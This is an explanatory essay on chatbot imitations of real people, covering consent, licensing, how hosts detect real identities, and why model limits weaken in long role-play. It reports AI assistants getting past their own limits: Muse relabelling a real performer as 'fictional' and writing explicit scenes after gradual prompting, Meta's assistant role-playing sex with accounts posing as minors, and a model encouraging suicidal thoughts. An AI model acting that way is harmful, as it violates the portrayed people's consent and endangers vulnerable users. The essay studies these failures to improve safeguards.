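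If he builds the bot from her messages, he usually also has to give those messages to a company. They may include her medical worries, her quarrels with her family or secrets about her friends. She has grounds to object to that disclosure even if he never flirts with the bot. Wellyanto and colleagues note that commercial assistants can now connect to people's message archives. The strongest public objection to one such release was that the other people in the conversations had not consented.

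As with the colleague program, users can correct these copies, but a correction doesn't necessarily make the copy more accurate. Under the instructions in skills.sh's *Ex.skill Creator (Claude Code Edition)*, the assistant should update the copy when the user says "She should be" as well as "She wouldn't do that". A man can therefore replace the woman he remembers with one he would prefer, while keeping her name and turns of phrase. He can also restore an earlier version or delete the copy, but she can't do either.

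Wellyanto and colleagues tested how closely such a copy can imitate someone by building one of an author of their own study from ten years of personal messages. The system combined instructions about the author's style, personality and life with a search of the message archive. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues then tried to identify the real author in short text chats.

They chose the system over a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the copy was as convincing as the author or more convincing than a friend. The game was also an easy test of shared history, because it gave players a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and discouraged personal questions. The paper also describes another study, in which copies built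 from private messages failed to convince acquaintances but did much better with strangers.

A former partner knows far more about the person being imitated than an acquaintance does, so he may notice many of the bot's mistakes. But he isn't looking for them, and he can correct the bot whenever it disappoints him.

The chats can also hurt someone other than the person portrayed. Zhang reports a debate in China about whether a romance with a chatbot copy of an ex is emotional cheating. A man's new girlfriend may feel betrayed even if she knows he is talking to software, because she worries about how he feels about the real woman.

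The case for asking a former partner's permission before making a chatbot that imitates her is good whenever the chatbot uses her private messages, and stronger if it is sexual. The case is weakest when a man writes a non-sexual chatbot from his own memories and keeps it on his own computer. After a bad separation, she may not want to be asked. If contacting her would be harassment, he should act as if she had refused.

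### Agreement does not guarantee control

Consent answers most of the objections above. On Kirkpatrick's view, a person can release others from their duty to leave her identity alone, even if the result harms her. On De Ruiter's less permissive view, if a politician approved a fake recording of himself insulting a minority, planning to deny it later, it would still be wrong because of what he intended. The portrayed person's consent also doesn't excuse deceiving the user.

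CarynAI was an early romantic chatbot that imitated a real person with her permission. The influencer Caryn Marjorie launched it with Forever Voices in May 2023 as a virtual girlfriend that charged a dollar a minute, and it earned about $72,000 in its first week. Marjorie soon said it had "gone rogue" by having explicit conversations she had not wanted. She later moved the bot to another company, then shut it down in early 2024. She had agreed to be imitated and had promoted the bot, but that didn't give her control over its replies.

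OhChat's agreements with performers cover sexual content. CNN reported in August 2025 that the service builds a chatbot copy of a performer from about 30 pictures and half an hour of conversation. Performers choose how explicit the copy may be, which gives them a limit to enforce that a general licence to use their likeness would not. They receive 80% of the revenue, and subscribers pay $5 to $30 a month. OhChat's licensed copies have included the model Katie Price and the actress Carmen Electra.

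Meta paid actors including John Cena, Kristen Bell and Judi Dench to let its assistant speak in their voices. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation published in April 2025, Meta had assured the actors that it would not allow sexual conversations, but the assistant would engage in sexual role-play in their voices, including with test accounts that posed as minors.

Meta called the tests manufactured and unrepresentative, but it restricted sexual role-play for minors' accounts and explicit audio in the licensed voices. Disney, which owns the character Anna that Bell voices in *Frozen*, said it had never authorised such use of its characters and demanded that Meta stop. The actors had licensed their voices for an ordinary assistant, so their consent didn't cover sexual role-play. Even if it had, sexual role-play with a child would still have been unacceptable.

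### What a licence should settle

A useful licence covers what the copy may do as well as whose name it may use. "Romantic" is too vague, since it could mean a compliment or an explicit scene. The person portrayed should be able to allow flirting but refuse sex, or allow sex but refuse violence or humiliation. They also need to decide whether the same limits apply to text, voice and pictures.

Consent can also depend on the audience. A performer may agree to a chatbot copy of herself for paying adults but not to free samples of it on a social network. The platform hosting the copy then has a duty to check users' ages, because she can't do it herself. If a woman agrees to a private copy for her boyfriend, he shouldn't treat that as permission to publish it.

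Permission also needs an end date. A singer might license a chatbot copy for one tour, while a private agreement between partners should normally end with the relationship. Otherwise, a chatbot that a woman agreed to as a loving joke in 2026 could be used years later by her former partner as a sexual copy of her.

*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* also asks whether people can revoke consent. They should be able to revoke consent to a sexual copy at any time, as they can with sex itself. Commercial hosts will object that they have spent money on the copy and that subscribers have paid in advance. A contract can provide for refunds or a fee without keeping the copy in use. It should also require the host to delete the persona and the cloned voice, though nobody can recall the transcripts and recordings that users have already saved.

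Control over changes to the chatbot is harder to write into a contract. A host might replace the underlying model or add pictures, and a copy that used to decline explicit requests might start accepting them. The licence should let the person portrayed test and reject such changes before subscribers see them. She also needs regular reports of violations, because she can't see the private chats where they happen.

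A 2024 California law limits how vague some of these contracts can be. A term that lets a digital replica do work a performer would otherwise have done in person doesn't bind her if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and she had neither a lawyer nor a union to represent her. Like the other replica laws, it doesn't cover text, so the parties to a text-only licence have to set that standard themselves. They should also specify what happens if the host fails or sells its business, so that a buyer can't acquire someone's sexual copy without asking her again.

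## How can a system tell that a user's character is a real person?

A host cannot enforce a licence, or notice that one is missing, unless it knows whom a character portrays. Some creators say who it is, but a persona that begins "You are Marta from payroll" could describe a real colleague or an invented one. The host's only evidence is the persona's text, any picture or voice that comes with it, and whatever the user types later.

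### Matching names against a list

The simplest filter compares the names in a persona with a list of real people. It is fast, and a list of public figures reveals nothing new about anyone on it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) used a list of 48,000 people to search the text attached to a large collection of web images. Everyone on the list had Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages, which most streamers and local politicians would not have. The researchers also dropped names that often mean something else, such as "50 Cent", so a persona filter that did the same would let through a bot of the rapper.

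Blocking a common name also affects other people who share it. In 2024 ChatGPT ended any chat in which a user typed "David Mayer", according to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that the block was meant for a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a militant using the same name, but it affected every other David Mayer too. OpenAI had not aimed these blocks at persona bots, but they show that putting people on a block list can harm their privacy. Users worked out which names were on the list and speculated publicly about the reasons, drawing attention that a stalking victim would want to avoid.

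Software also has to recognise that a word is a name. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested 12 language models on over 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a place or a mineral. Models mistook the real surname "Adomite", for example, for a substance. The models' detection rate was 20–40% lower for such names than for common ones, and even the strongest models missed up to 20%. Instructions in the text could make Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to analyse conversations, four times more likely to overlook these names. Persona prompts may cause the same problem, because they consist largely of instructions.

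Even a perfect name detector would not show that the person exists. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that marks private people's names and other personal details. It can run on a laptop, so nobody has to send the text to a company. When a clue such as "the patient's name is" came before the name, the filter found 99.4% of names, and 91.2% of the names it marked were correct. Without a clue, those figures fell to 88.5% and 78.2%. But a language model wrote the test examples, so the people in them were presumably invented. A filter that correctly marks invented people's names cannot tell a real person from a fictional one.

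### Linking a name to a known person

A system can identify a real person more reliably by checking the name together with other details. If a persona gives a singer's first name, her home town and the title of an album, the system looks for one known person who fits all three. The extra details also help with common names, because few people named David Mayer are theatre historians.

The closest evidence from persona bots comes from Lee and Joseph, who had people read 150 Character.AI greetings and compared their answers with the fandom labels assigned by software. When a greeting contained a fandom name of two or more words, or several fandom names, the readers always agreed that the character belonged to a fandom, and their choice of fandom matched the software's label 92% of the time. When it contained only one single-word fandom name, they saw a link to any fandom in 65% of cases. Most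 of these fandoms are based on fiction, so the study doesn't measure how well real people can be detected, but it does suggest that a first name alone is weak evidence.

Linking a character to a real person works poorly when little has been published about that person. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), an AI agent checked whether pairs of names in different languages referred to the same person, place or organisation. It mostly declined to decide when the name was obscure or shared by several people or places. This was sensible, because no method could have settled those cases from the information given.

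A system could search the web for more information about a character, but that is much more intrusive than checking a list. In one case in *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), researchers gave an AI system a person's name and asked for a summary of public information. The summary included the person's nationality, partial email addresses and phone numbers, places linked to their work, and references to pets. A companion app that ran this kind of search for every character named Marta would compile files on many real women whom no user had imitated.

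### Descriptions without a name

A persona can identify a real person without naming her, just as the phrase "Here's Johnny" identified Johnny Carson. Leaving out the name is also an obvious way to avoid a name filter. When the name is missing, the system has to work out who the description fits.

An AI system can often identify a real person from a description that omits their name, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) show in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They summarised the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed names and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so checking a million new characters would cost $1 million to $4 million.

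The method would probably do worse on personas. The people in the experiment had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they were not trying to hide, and the descriptions were based on what they had written themselves. Every description was also of a real person, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the agent would mistake an invented character for a real person.

This method also threatens privacy more than any other text method, because the same search can unmask an anonymous whistleblower. Lermen and colleagues suggest that model providers could train their models to refuse such requests, but a host that checked every persona this way would be making them routinely.

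### Faces, voices and likeness registries

A character's picture can show that it is based on a real person even when the text does not. The Character.AI bot of Jennifer Crecente, the murdered student, had a profile picture that matched images in news reports about her death, according to the Daily Dot (2024). An image search could have found the match before any of the bot's 69 chats. The same check would work for a living person whose picture is online, but not for a new photograph from a user's phone. Face recognition could identify the person in a new photograph, but it would also let the host identify almost anyone.

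A *likeness registry* limits that power by searching only for people who have signed up. YouTube has the best-known one. According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), it opened to creators in YouTube's partner programme on 21 October 2025 and to all creators aged 18 or over in May 2026, but is still unavailable in some countries. To enrol, a person provides government identification and a short video of their face. YouTube turns the video into a mathematical template and compares it once with each new upload. The enrolled person reviews the matches and decides what to do. Since August 2026, a match can lead to a claim that blocks the video. The uploader can dispute the claim, for example by saying that the person consented or that the video is parody.

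Enrolment also reduces people's privacy. YouTube stores the template, the face video and the person's legal name for up to three years after they last sign in, unless they withdraw. To find enrolled people, it must also scan everyone else in new videos, including children, though it says it discards those scans immediately.

YouTube does not appear to have published how many fakes the tool finds or misses. It warns on its help page that matches may include genuine footage. When the company extended the tool to some politicians and journalists in March 2026, it would not say who had access, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, said without giving figures that creators may see many matches but request very few removals, because most of the videos are fairly benign (techyes' *Youtube is expanding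 its ai deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026)). If he is right, finding a real person's face in a video is weak evidence that the person objects to it.

Voice matching is newer than face matching. YouTube added it in September 2026 to make face matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). On 4 December, the company began introducing a tool that finds AI imitations of singers' voices, for artists who opt in (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*).

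A companion app could use a similar registry to check its bots' pictures and cloned voices, but a text-only bot has neither. A registry of writing styles is conceivable, but a teacher who wanted protection from a bot built on her private messages would have to give the registry samples of those messages.

### Asking the user

A host can also ask each creator whether the character is based on a real person. This is cheap, and a yes-or-no answer reveals little personal information. It may work well with people who see nothing wrong in what they are doing, such as a user who already calls the character "my ex", but it will not stop someone who is willing to lie. Age checks based on users' own answers have the same weakness, as Dupré points out in *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People*. No published figure shows how many creators of persona bots would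 answer truthfully.

Asking for proof of permission would deter more users from lying. But the proof would include the name, and perhaps the identity document, of someone who may never have used the app.

### Actors, composites and accidental matches

A bot of Kylo Ren, a villain in the *Star Wars* films, will probably have a picture of Adam Driver, who played him. A face matcher would correctly identify Driver, even though the character is fictional. The text is better evidence of whom the bot is playing. If it talks about Driver's marriage rather than starships, it is playing Driver rather than the villain. A user can switch between the two in a single message, so a check made when the bot was created may not stay correct.

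Some characters combine details from several people. The Crecente bot had Jennifer's name and face, but its page described an expert in journalism who could discuss video games, which fits her uncle's career better than hers. A system that required every detail to match would have missed this bot, while one that accepted any single match would flag thousands of invented characters who share a first name or a job with a real person. Requiring two strong signals, such as a full name and a face, would have caught the bot without flagging most of those characters. But if a user gives an invented boss one manager's temper and another's taste in ties, and nobody who knows the managers would recognise either of them, the bot doesn't portray a real person in any useful sense.

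Invented characters can also match real people by accident, and ordinary users have no reason to guard against this. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes 37 fictional personas written for chatbots that talk to scammers. None was allowed to correspond to a real individual, and first names such as Alex and Casey were each reused for several personas to make an identifiable match less likely.

### People the model knows nothing about

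Models have much less information about private people than about film stars. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports interim results from two studies with 458 participants in total. For ordinary people, OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted only 11 of 50 personal features with at least 60% accuracy. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may do better. But a correct prediction doesn't prove that a model has information about the individual, since some features can be guessed from a name.

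*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) notes that models may make up details about a person when they have little context. Asking a model "Is Marta a real person?" is therefore unreliable. The model may invent a biography for her, or it may find nothing and wrongly treat her as fictional.

For private people, evidence that the character is real must come from the material the user supplies to build the copy. SourcePulse's *ex-skill* describes a program for copying former partners that stores shared memories separately from the persona.

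Some of this material is much stronger evidence than the rest that a character is real. A workplace means little by itself, because fictional people have jobs too. Shared memories are more suggestive, especially if the user corrects the bot about what really happened, though a novelist might do the same for the plot. Hundreds of pasted messages with dates, typos and routine dinner plans are hard to explain unless somebody sent them.

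A system can weigh these signals without finding out who Marta is, because it only has to judge whether the user is treating her as someone he knows. This is far less intrusive than a web search and works even if she isn't famous. The system will still misjudge some autobiographical fiction and some users who invent a past in great detail, and it can miss evidence spread across a long chat. In de Bourcy and colleagues' tests, the privacy filter found fewer private details as the distance grew between a code word's definition and its later use. A user who calls his colleague "M" could cause a similar problem without meaning to hide anything.

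Famous people are the easiest to protect because they appear on lists, models recognise them, and their pictures are widely available. Character.AI's restrictions on minors' accounts had gaps, but Dupré found that they did block bots of Elon Musk, Selena Gomez and Billie Eilish. A pupil's bot of his teacher would be much harder to detect, even though she has to face him in class.

### What a 95% detection rate would mean

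Accuracy figures for such filters can mislead, because most characters are probably not based on real people. Suppose users create 1,000,000 new characters, and a filter catches 95% of those based on real people but wrongly flags 2% of the others. The table shows the results if 5% of the characters are based on real people, and if only 0.5% are.

| Invented example | 5% are real people | 0.5% are real people |
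|---|---|---|
| Characters based on real people | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Real people the filter finds | 47,500 | 4,750 |
| Real people it misses | 2,500 | 250 |
| Other characters it wrongly flags | 19,000 | 19,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 71% | About 19% |

The filter has the same error rates in both columns. But when real people are rarer, it has fewer to find and slightly more fictional characters to flag by mistake, so about four in five flags are wrong. For 71% of flags to be correct again, the share of fictional characters it wrongly flags would have to fall from 2% to about 0.2%.

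A system can also avoid wrong flags by acting only when it is very confident, but then it misses more people. Lermen and colleagues calculated this trade-off for a method that matched the older and newer halves of Reddit users' histories. If only one user in 10,000 had a match to find, 90% of the method's answers could still be correct, but it would find only about 9% of the true matches.

The 95% figure could also hide a failure to detect private people. If 47,500 of the 50,000 real people in the first column were celebrities and 2,500 were private people, a filter that caught every celebrity and no private people would still catch 95% overall. A host should therefore measure the detection rate for each group separately.

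No published study appears to have measured how well any filter detects real people in persona prompts, or what share of new characters are based on real people. Lee and Joseph's figures for real people count interactions, most of which go to a small share of bots, so they don't show this share. A host could estimate it by checking a random sample of new characters by hand, though reviewers would often have no better way to identify private people than asking the creator.

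## What should the model do once it knows, and does the limit hold?

Once a system has good evidence that "Marta from payroll" is a real colleague of the user, the model can do more than obey or refuse. The table lists five responses, from least to most strict, each with a case it fits.

| Response | Case it fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Play along | A satirist has a living prime minister explain in verse why the trains are late | Satire needs a recognisable target |
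| Play along without romance | A man practises apologising to his former partner | The practice requires her reactions, but not her affection |
| Step out of character to state the facts | A fan goes on a chaste date with a pop star | He can enjoy the story as long as he knows she has no part in it |
| Move to an openly invented character | A user asks for explicit sex with a named performer | He can have an explicit story without using her identity |
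| Refuse | Anyone asks for a sexual scene with a minor | No change of name or framing makes it acceptable |

The pop star's case is the most debatable, because a fan who wrote the persona himself already knows he is talking to a chatbot. One sentence saying so at the start is probably enough, and the model can then return to the role-played date. It should break character again if he sincerely asks whether she is real, or if he says he has booked a train to her next concert and asks where they will meet.

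A user who asks the model to play the named performer may say that she has agreed to it. The model can't verify that in a chat, even when it is true. Her permission is more useful to a host that can verify it and offer a licensed copy.

The refusal applies when the persona is a young star, an invented character under 18, or an adult celebrity "as she was at fifteen", and whenever the user is under 18. The model should not offer an invented substitute here, because the substitute would be a minor too. It should also refuse in its own voice, because a character who says she is tired only postpones the scene. Some Character.AI bots similarly suggested waiting after a filter blocked their messages to supposed children.

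### What over-refusal costs

A provider could avoid most of these judgements by training its model to decline to play any real person, but this would also turn away many users who have no romantic purpose. A woman who wants to tell a former boyfriend to stop calling may need to hear his usual excuses to practise answering them. An employee may want to rehearse a complaint with an imitation of the manager it concerns. A generic character gives them poorer practice because the difficulty lies in how that particular person argues. If the assistant refuses, they can take the same request, and the same private messages, to a small companion site with fewer checks.

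In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, users described rehearsing relationships as one of the benefits, though the posts don't show that it works. Some users also complained that characters became romantic or sexual when the users didn't want it, which is a reason to allow the rehearsal and keep the romance out.

Practising with a bot may do harm if the bot is too obliging. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) examined 1,674 dialogues between simulated users and the companion app Replika, and found that supportive or mirroring replies could reinforce harmful behaviour. A bot that imitates a former partner and accepts every apology immediately is too obliging in the same way. It should be able to portray the former partner as still angry, or as not wanting to hear from the user again.

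### The Muse test

In November 2026 the adult performer Vanniall tested what Meta's assistant, Muse, would do when it was clear whom it was playing. Fans had told her that they used chatbots to practise talking to her, so she posed as one of these fans. Cole (2026) describes the result in *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People*.

Muse had already identified Vanniall as a real person when it agreed to play her at a convention. Before the role-play began, it had summarised her public profile, including her complaints about AI deepfakes of herself and about Meta's tolerance of sexual chat with Muse.

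Muse's limits were good at first. When the supposed fan asked for a Vanniall who would never say no, Muse declined and said it would keep to a friendly meeting. The fan then said the event was an adult one and suggested that Muse could work out from her career what she would accept. Muse declined again, saying, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." Kirkpatrick makes much the same point about the pornographic actor who agreed to one film but not to a generated copy of it.

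Yet Muse created a "fictional" version of Vanniall that was indistinguishable from the real one, and sexually explicit role-play followed. The character accepted and escalated every advance. The scene was set at a convention, where a drunken fan had once grabbed the real Vanniall and pulled her towards the toilets until she threatened to call security.

In *Meta Grants More Freedom to Chatbots Than Sex Workers (with Vanniall)*, Cole (2026) quotes Vanniall's objection that the character never suggested stopping or going somewhere else, although the fan had said he wanted to learn how to talk to women. Vanniall also has a public schedule, so a real fan who had practised this way would know where to find her. Cole's own test of Muse had a similar result. Two tests can't show how often Muse behaves like this, but "light prompting" was enough to reach the limits and to get past them.

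Muse later wrote that it had crossed a major line. This is weak evidence of what the model had detected earlier, since chatbots readily agree with users who complain. But if the model could identify the finished scene as a violation, a separate check might have flagged it before the user saw it.

### When does a new name change anything?

For an explicit request, the table recommends moving to an invented character. Muse appeared to do this but changed only the label, from "real" to "fictional".

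Changing the name makes a difference if the character also becomes a different person. One test is to imagine showing the character's description, without the name, to someone who knows the performer's work. If that person would identify her from her job, looks and catchphrases, the character still portrays her. JanitorAI's rule against slightly altered names and California's common-law right of publicity lead to much the same answer.

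The user's reaction to substitutions also helps show what he wanted. Suppose the model proposes a performer from another city who is ten years older and has a different history. If the user is happy with her, he wanted an explicit story. If he restores the original details one by one until only the name differs, he wanted the real woman, and the model should stop accepting changes.

For this reason the model should invent a character instead of asking the user to describe one. Starting a new conversation also helps, because earlier messages about a real performer will shape the invented character.

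A user can still picture the real performer as he reads, and the model doesn't need to prevent that. Novelists have long based characters on people they know, and a model that rejected every resemblance would be of little use to them. A resemblance matters more when the scene is explicit, and even more when the user publishes it and others can recognise the performer.

### Why a limit weakens during a conversation

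Muse's limits held at the start of the conversation but had failed by the end. *Drift* is a model's gradual departure from limits it kept at the start of a long conversation, and it has more than one cause.

A persona comes with its own instructions, such as to stay in character, be devoted and never mention being an AI, and a refusal breaks them. Providers train their models to put the provider's rules first, but both the rules and the persona still influence the reply. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) tested two models that reason in writing before they answer, giving them assigned personas, and found that reasoning reduced the problem but did not remove it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still complied with 17.9% of harmful requests and QwQ-32B with 15.2%.

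Small steps add to the problem. A friendly meeting becomes an adult event, then a private one, and each request goes only slightly beyond what the model has already written. If the model compares each new message only with the previous one, it will find little wrong. It would have to compare the new message with the first one to detect how far the scene has moved.

Early text also loses influence as a conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suspected that part of the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier text when it chooses the next word. A system prompt that made up most of the text at the start is a small fraction of it after an hour, so the model has more text to weigh against it.

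Reminding a model of its limits can help it keep to them. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), the small model Llama 3.1 8B had to follow fixed constraints, including a word limit, while conflicting requests accumulated. It exceeded the word limit in the second and third turns, then complied again in the fourth, when the researchers restated the constraints. The larger GPT-4.1 complied throughout. The example concerns a word limit rather than a sexual boundary, but a host could just as easily remind the model every few messages that the character is a real person.

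Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift inside three downloadable models. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it answered a fixed set of questions. They subtracted the average activity for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. The difference is a direction, the "Assistant Axis", and a model's position along it shows how far the model has moved from its trained character.

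The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis during coding and other practical tasks, but moved away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the models' activity within its normal range along the axis made harmful replies rarer without reducing the models' abilities.

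A lonely user's romance with a persona bot could easily produce the same movement, but the remedy would be awkward there because a persona bot is not supposed to act like the assistant. If a host kept the model too close to its assistant character, a bot imitating a singer would go back to being an assistant that knows a lot about her.

### How often models fail as the chat gets longer

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as companions in conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. They used language models to generate 1,300 combinations of user, companion and situation, covering 13 kinds of harm such as sexual misconduct, manipulation and encouragement of self-harm. One model played the user and pressed for the harmful behaviour. The tested model saw only its character description and the conversation. Another model then judged whether the companion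 had engaged in that behaviour.

| Model | Downloadable? | Unsafe after 1 turn | Unsafe after 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Yes | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Yes | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | Yes | 2.6% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | No | 9.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 12.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 16.9% | 49.8% |
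| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | No | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 23.0% | 57.9% |
| Average | | 9.8% | 28.1% |

The average nearly tripled, but that doesn't prove the models' limits weakened, because a seven-turn chat gives a model seven chances to fail instead of one. Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, 56% did so by the third reply and only 16% in the last two replies. If the limits had steadily weakened, late failures should have been more common. The results are better evidence that short tests are misleading, since 84% of these failures came after the first reply.

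The rates also overstate everyday risk, because the simulated user was trying to cause a failure and the researchers had chosen the most effective model for that role. All the characters were invented, so the study does not measure how models treat real people.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) found that models became more cautious over much longer conversations. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The researchers tested each conversation at ten different lengths by adding questions from a safety test. At first, the models in character answered more harmful questions than they did without a persona. Later they refused more of them, behaved increasingly like the ordinary assistant, and became worse at playing the character.

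The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues added a harmful question to an unrelated conversation, while Liao and colleagues' simulated user worked towards the harm from the start. A model seems to drift back towards its trained behaviour when the user doesn't steer it, but a user who keeps steering can move it away from that behaviour.

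In conversations that centred on the character, the extra caution also made the models refuse harmless questions more often, especially requests for information about public or fictional people. A satirist who has spent an hour with an imitation of a minister could have such a request refused.

### Where a limit can sit

A limit that a provider trains into a model applies in every private chat and every app that uses the model. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) proposes training a safe role into the model, so that it can fall back on its own character when a user assigns it another. But training is slow to change, so it can't keep up with monthly changes in which performers have licensed chatbot copies of themselves.

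A system prompt can include that kind of detail, and a host can rewrite it in a minute. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a "Safety Monitor" persona in the prompt raised the refusal rate on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%, so the model still failed to refuse 29% of them. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* cites earlier research in which positive personas gave only limited protection.

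A separate output check reads each reply before the user does and doesn't have to stay in character, but it often misjudges replies. Liao and colleagues tried several checks on 857 examples, 62% of them unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 classified 49% correctly, fewer than if it had labelled every example unsafe. The researchers then trained the same model on companion chatbots' failures from their own tests, which raised its accuracy to 74% but still left about one error in four. For persona bots, the check would also need to know who the character is, because an explicit scene is acceptable with an invented singer but not with a real one.

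Account-level memory could carry a limit from one chat to the next. If a user says on Monday that Marta works with him, the model could use that to apply the limit on Friday, when he calls her "M" and asks for a love scene. OpenAI's latest Model Spec adds a subsection on how models should use memories and other context to understand what people intend, according to Newsroom America.

Memory can also make a bad request look reasonable. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that adding stored persona profiles to an agent's memories raised its compliance with unsafe requests by about another 7%. A six-month record of "dating" Marta would give the model many reasons to continue. Storing only the limit, in a single line, would be safer, though that line is still information about Marta.

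Publishing rules apply when a user shares a bot or a transcript, and a host can then ask for proof of permission without reading anyone's private chats. Meta's community rules limit detailed descriptions of sexual activity in posts, as 林 notes, so a scene that Muse wrote for a user in private could break the rules if he posted it. Enforcing them would keep other people from seeing a scene about Vanniall, but would not address the fan's private practice with a chatbot playing her.

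Several safeguards work better than one, provided they fail in different cases. If a model produced a forbidden scene in 10 of 100 attempts and a separate check caught seven of those, three would get through. But a real person's double labelled "fictional" could get past both, because the check might accept the label just as the model did.

### What survives when anyone can download the model

Someone who downloads a model gets its weights, the numbers set during training, and so also gets any limits that training produced. The provider's system prompt, output check and account memory stay on its servers.

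The new owner can then weaken the training, sometimes without meaning to. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) compared 95 role-specific models before and after further training for role-play, and found that this training alone made them noticeably less safe. The paper proposes a training method that reduces the damage by keeping the model's responses to selected harmful examples close to the original ones, but the owner has to choose to use it.

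Owners can also alter a model's internal activity directly. In *Persona Non Grata*, imposing personas this way sharply increased the risk from the DeepSeek model. The direction that Lu and colleagues used to keep models near the assistant persona can also push them away from it.

Two downloadable models, MiMo V2.6 Pro and GLM 5.3 Flash, failed in fewer than 10% of the seven-turn tests, while GPT-4o mini and Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, which only their makers can run, failed in about half. The developer of a companion app can start with a low failure rate by choosing the model carefully and leaving its safety training alone, and can then add an output check and publishing rules.

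People who run the model at home can remove any technical limit on it. The licence and the law still apply to them, but are hard to enforce in private. Host platforms and payment companies can restrain them only if they try to publish the bot or sell access to it.
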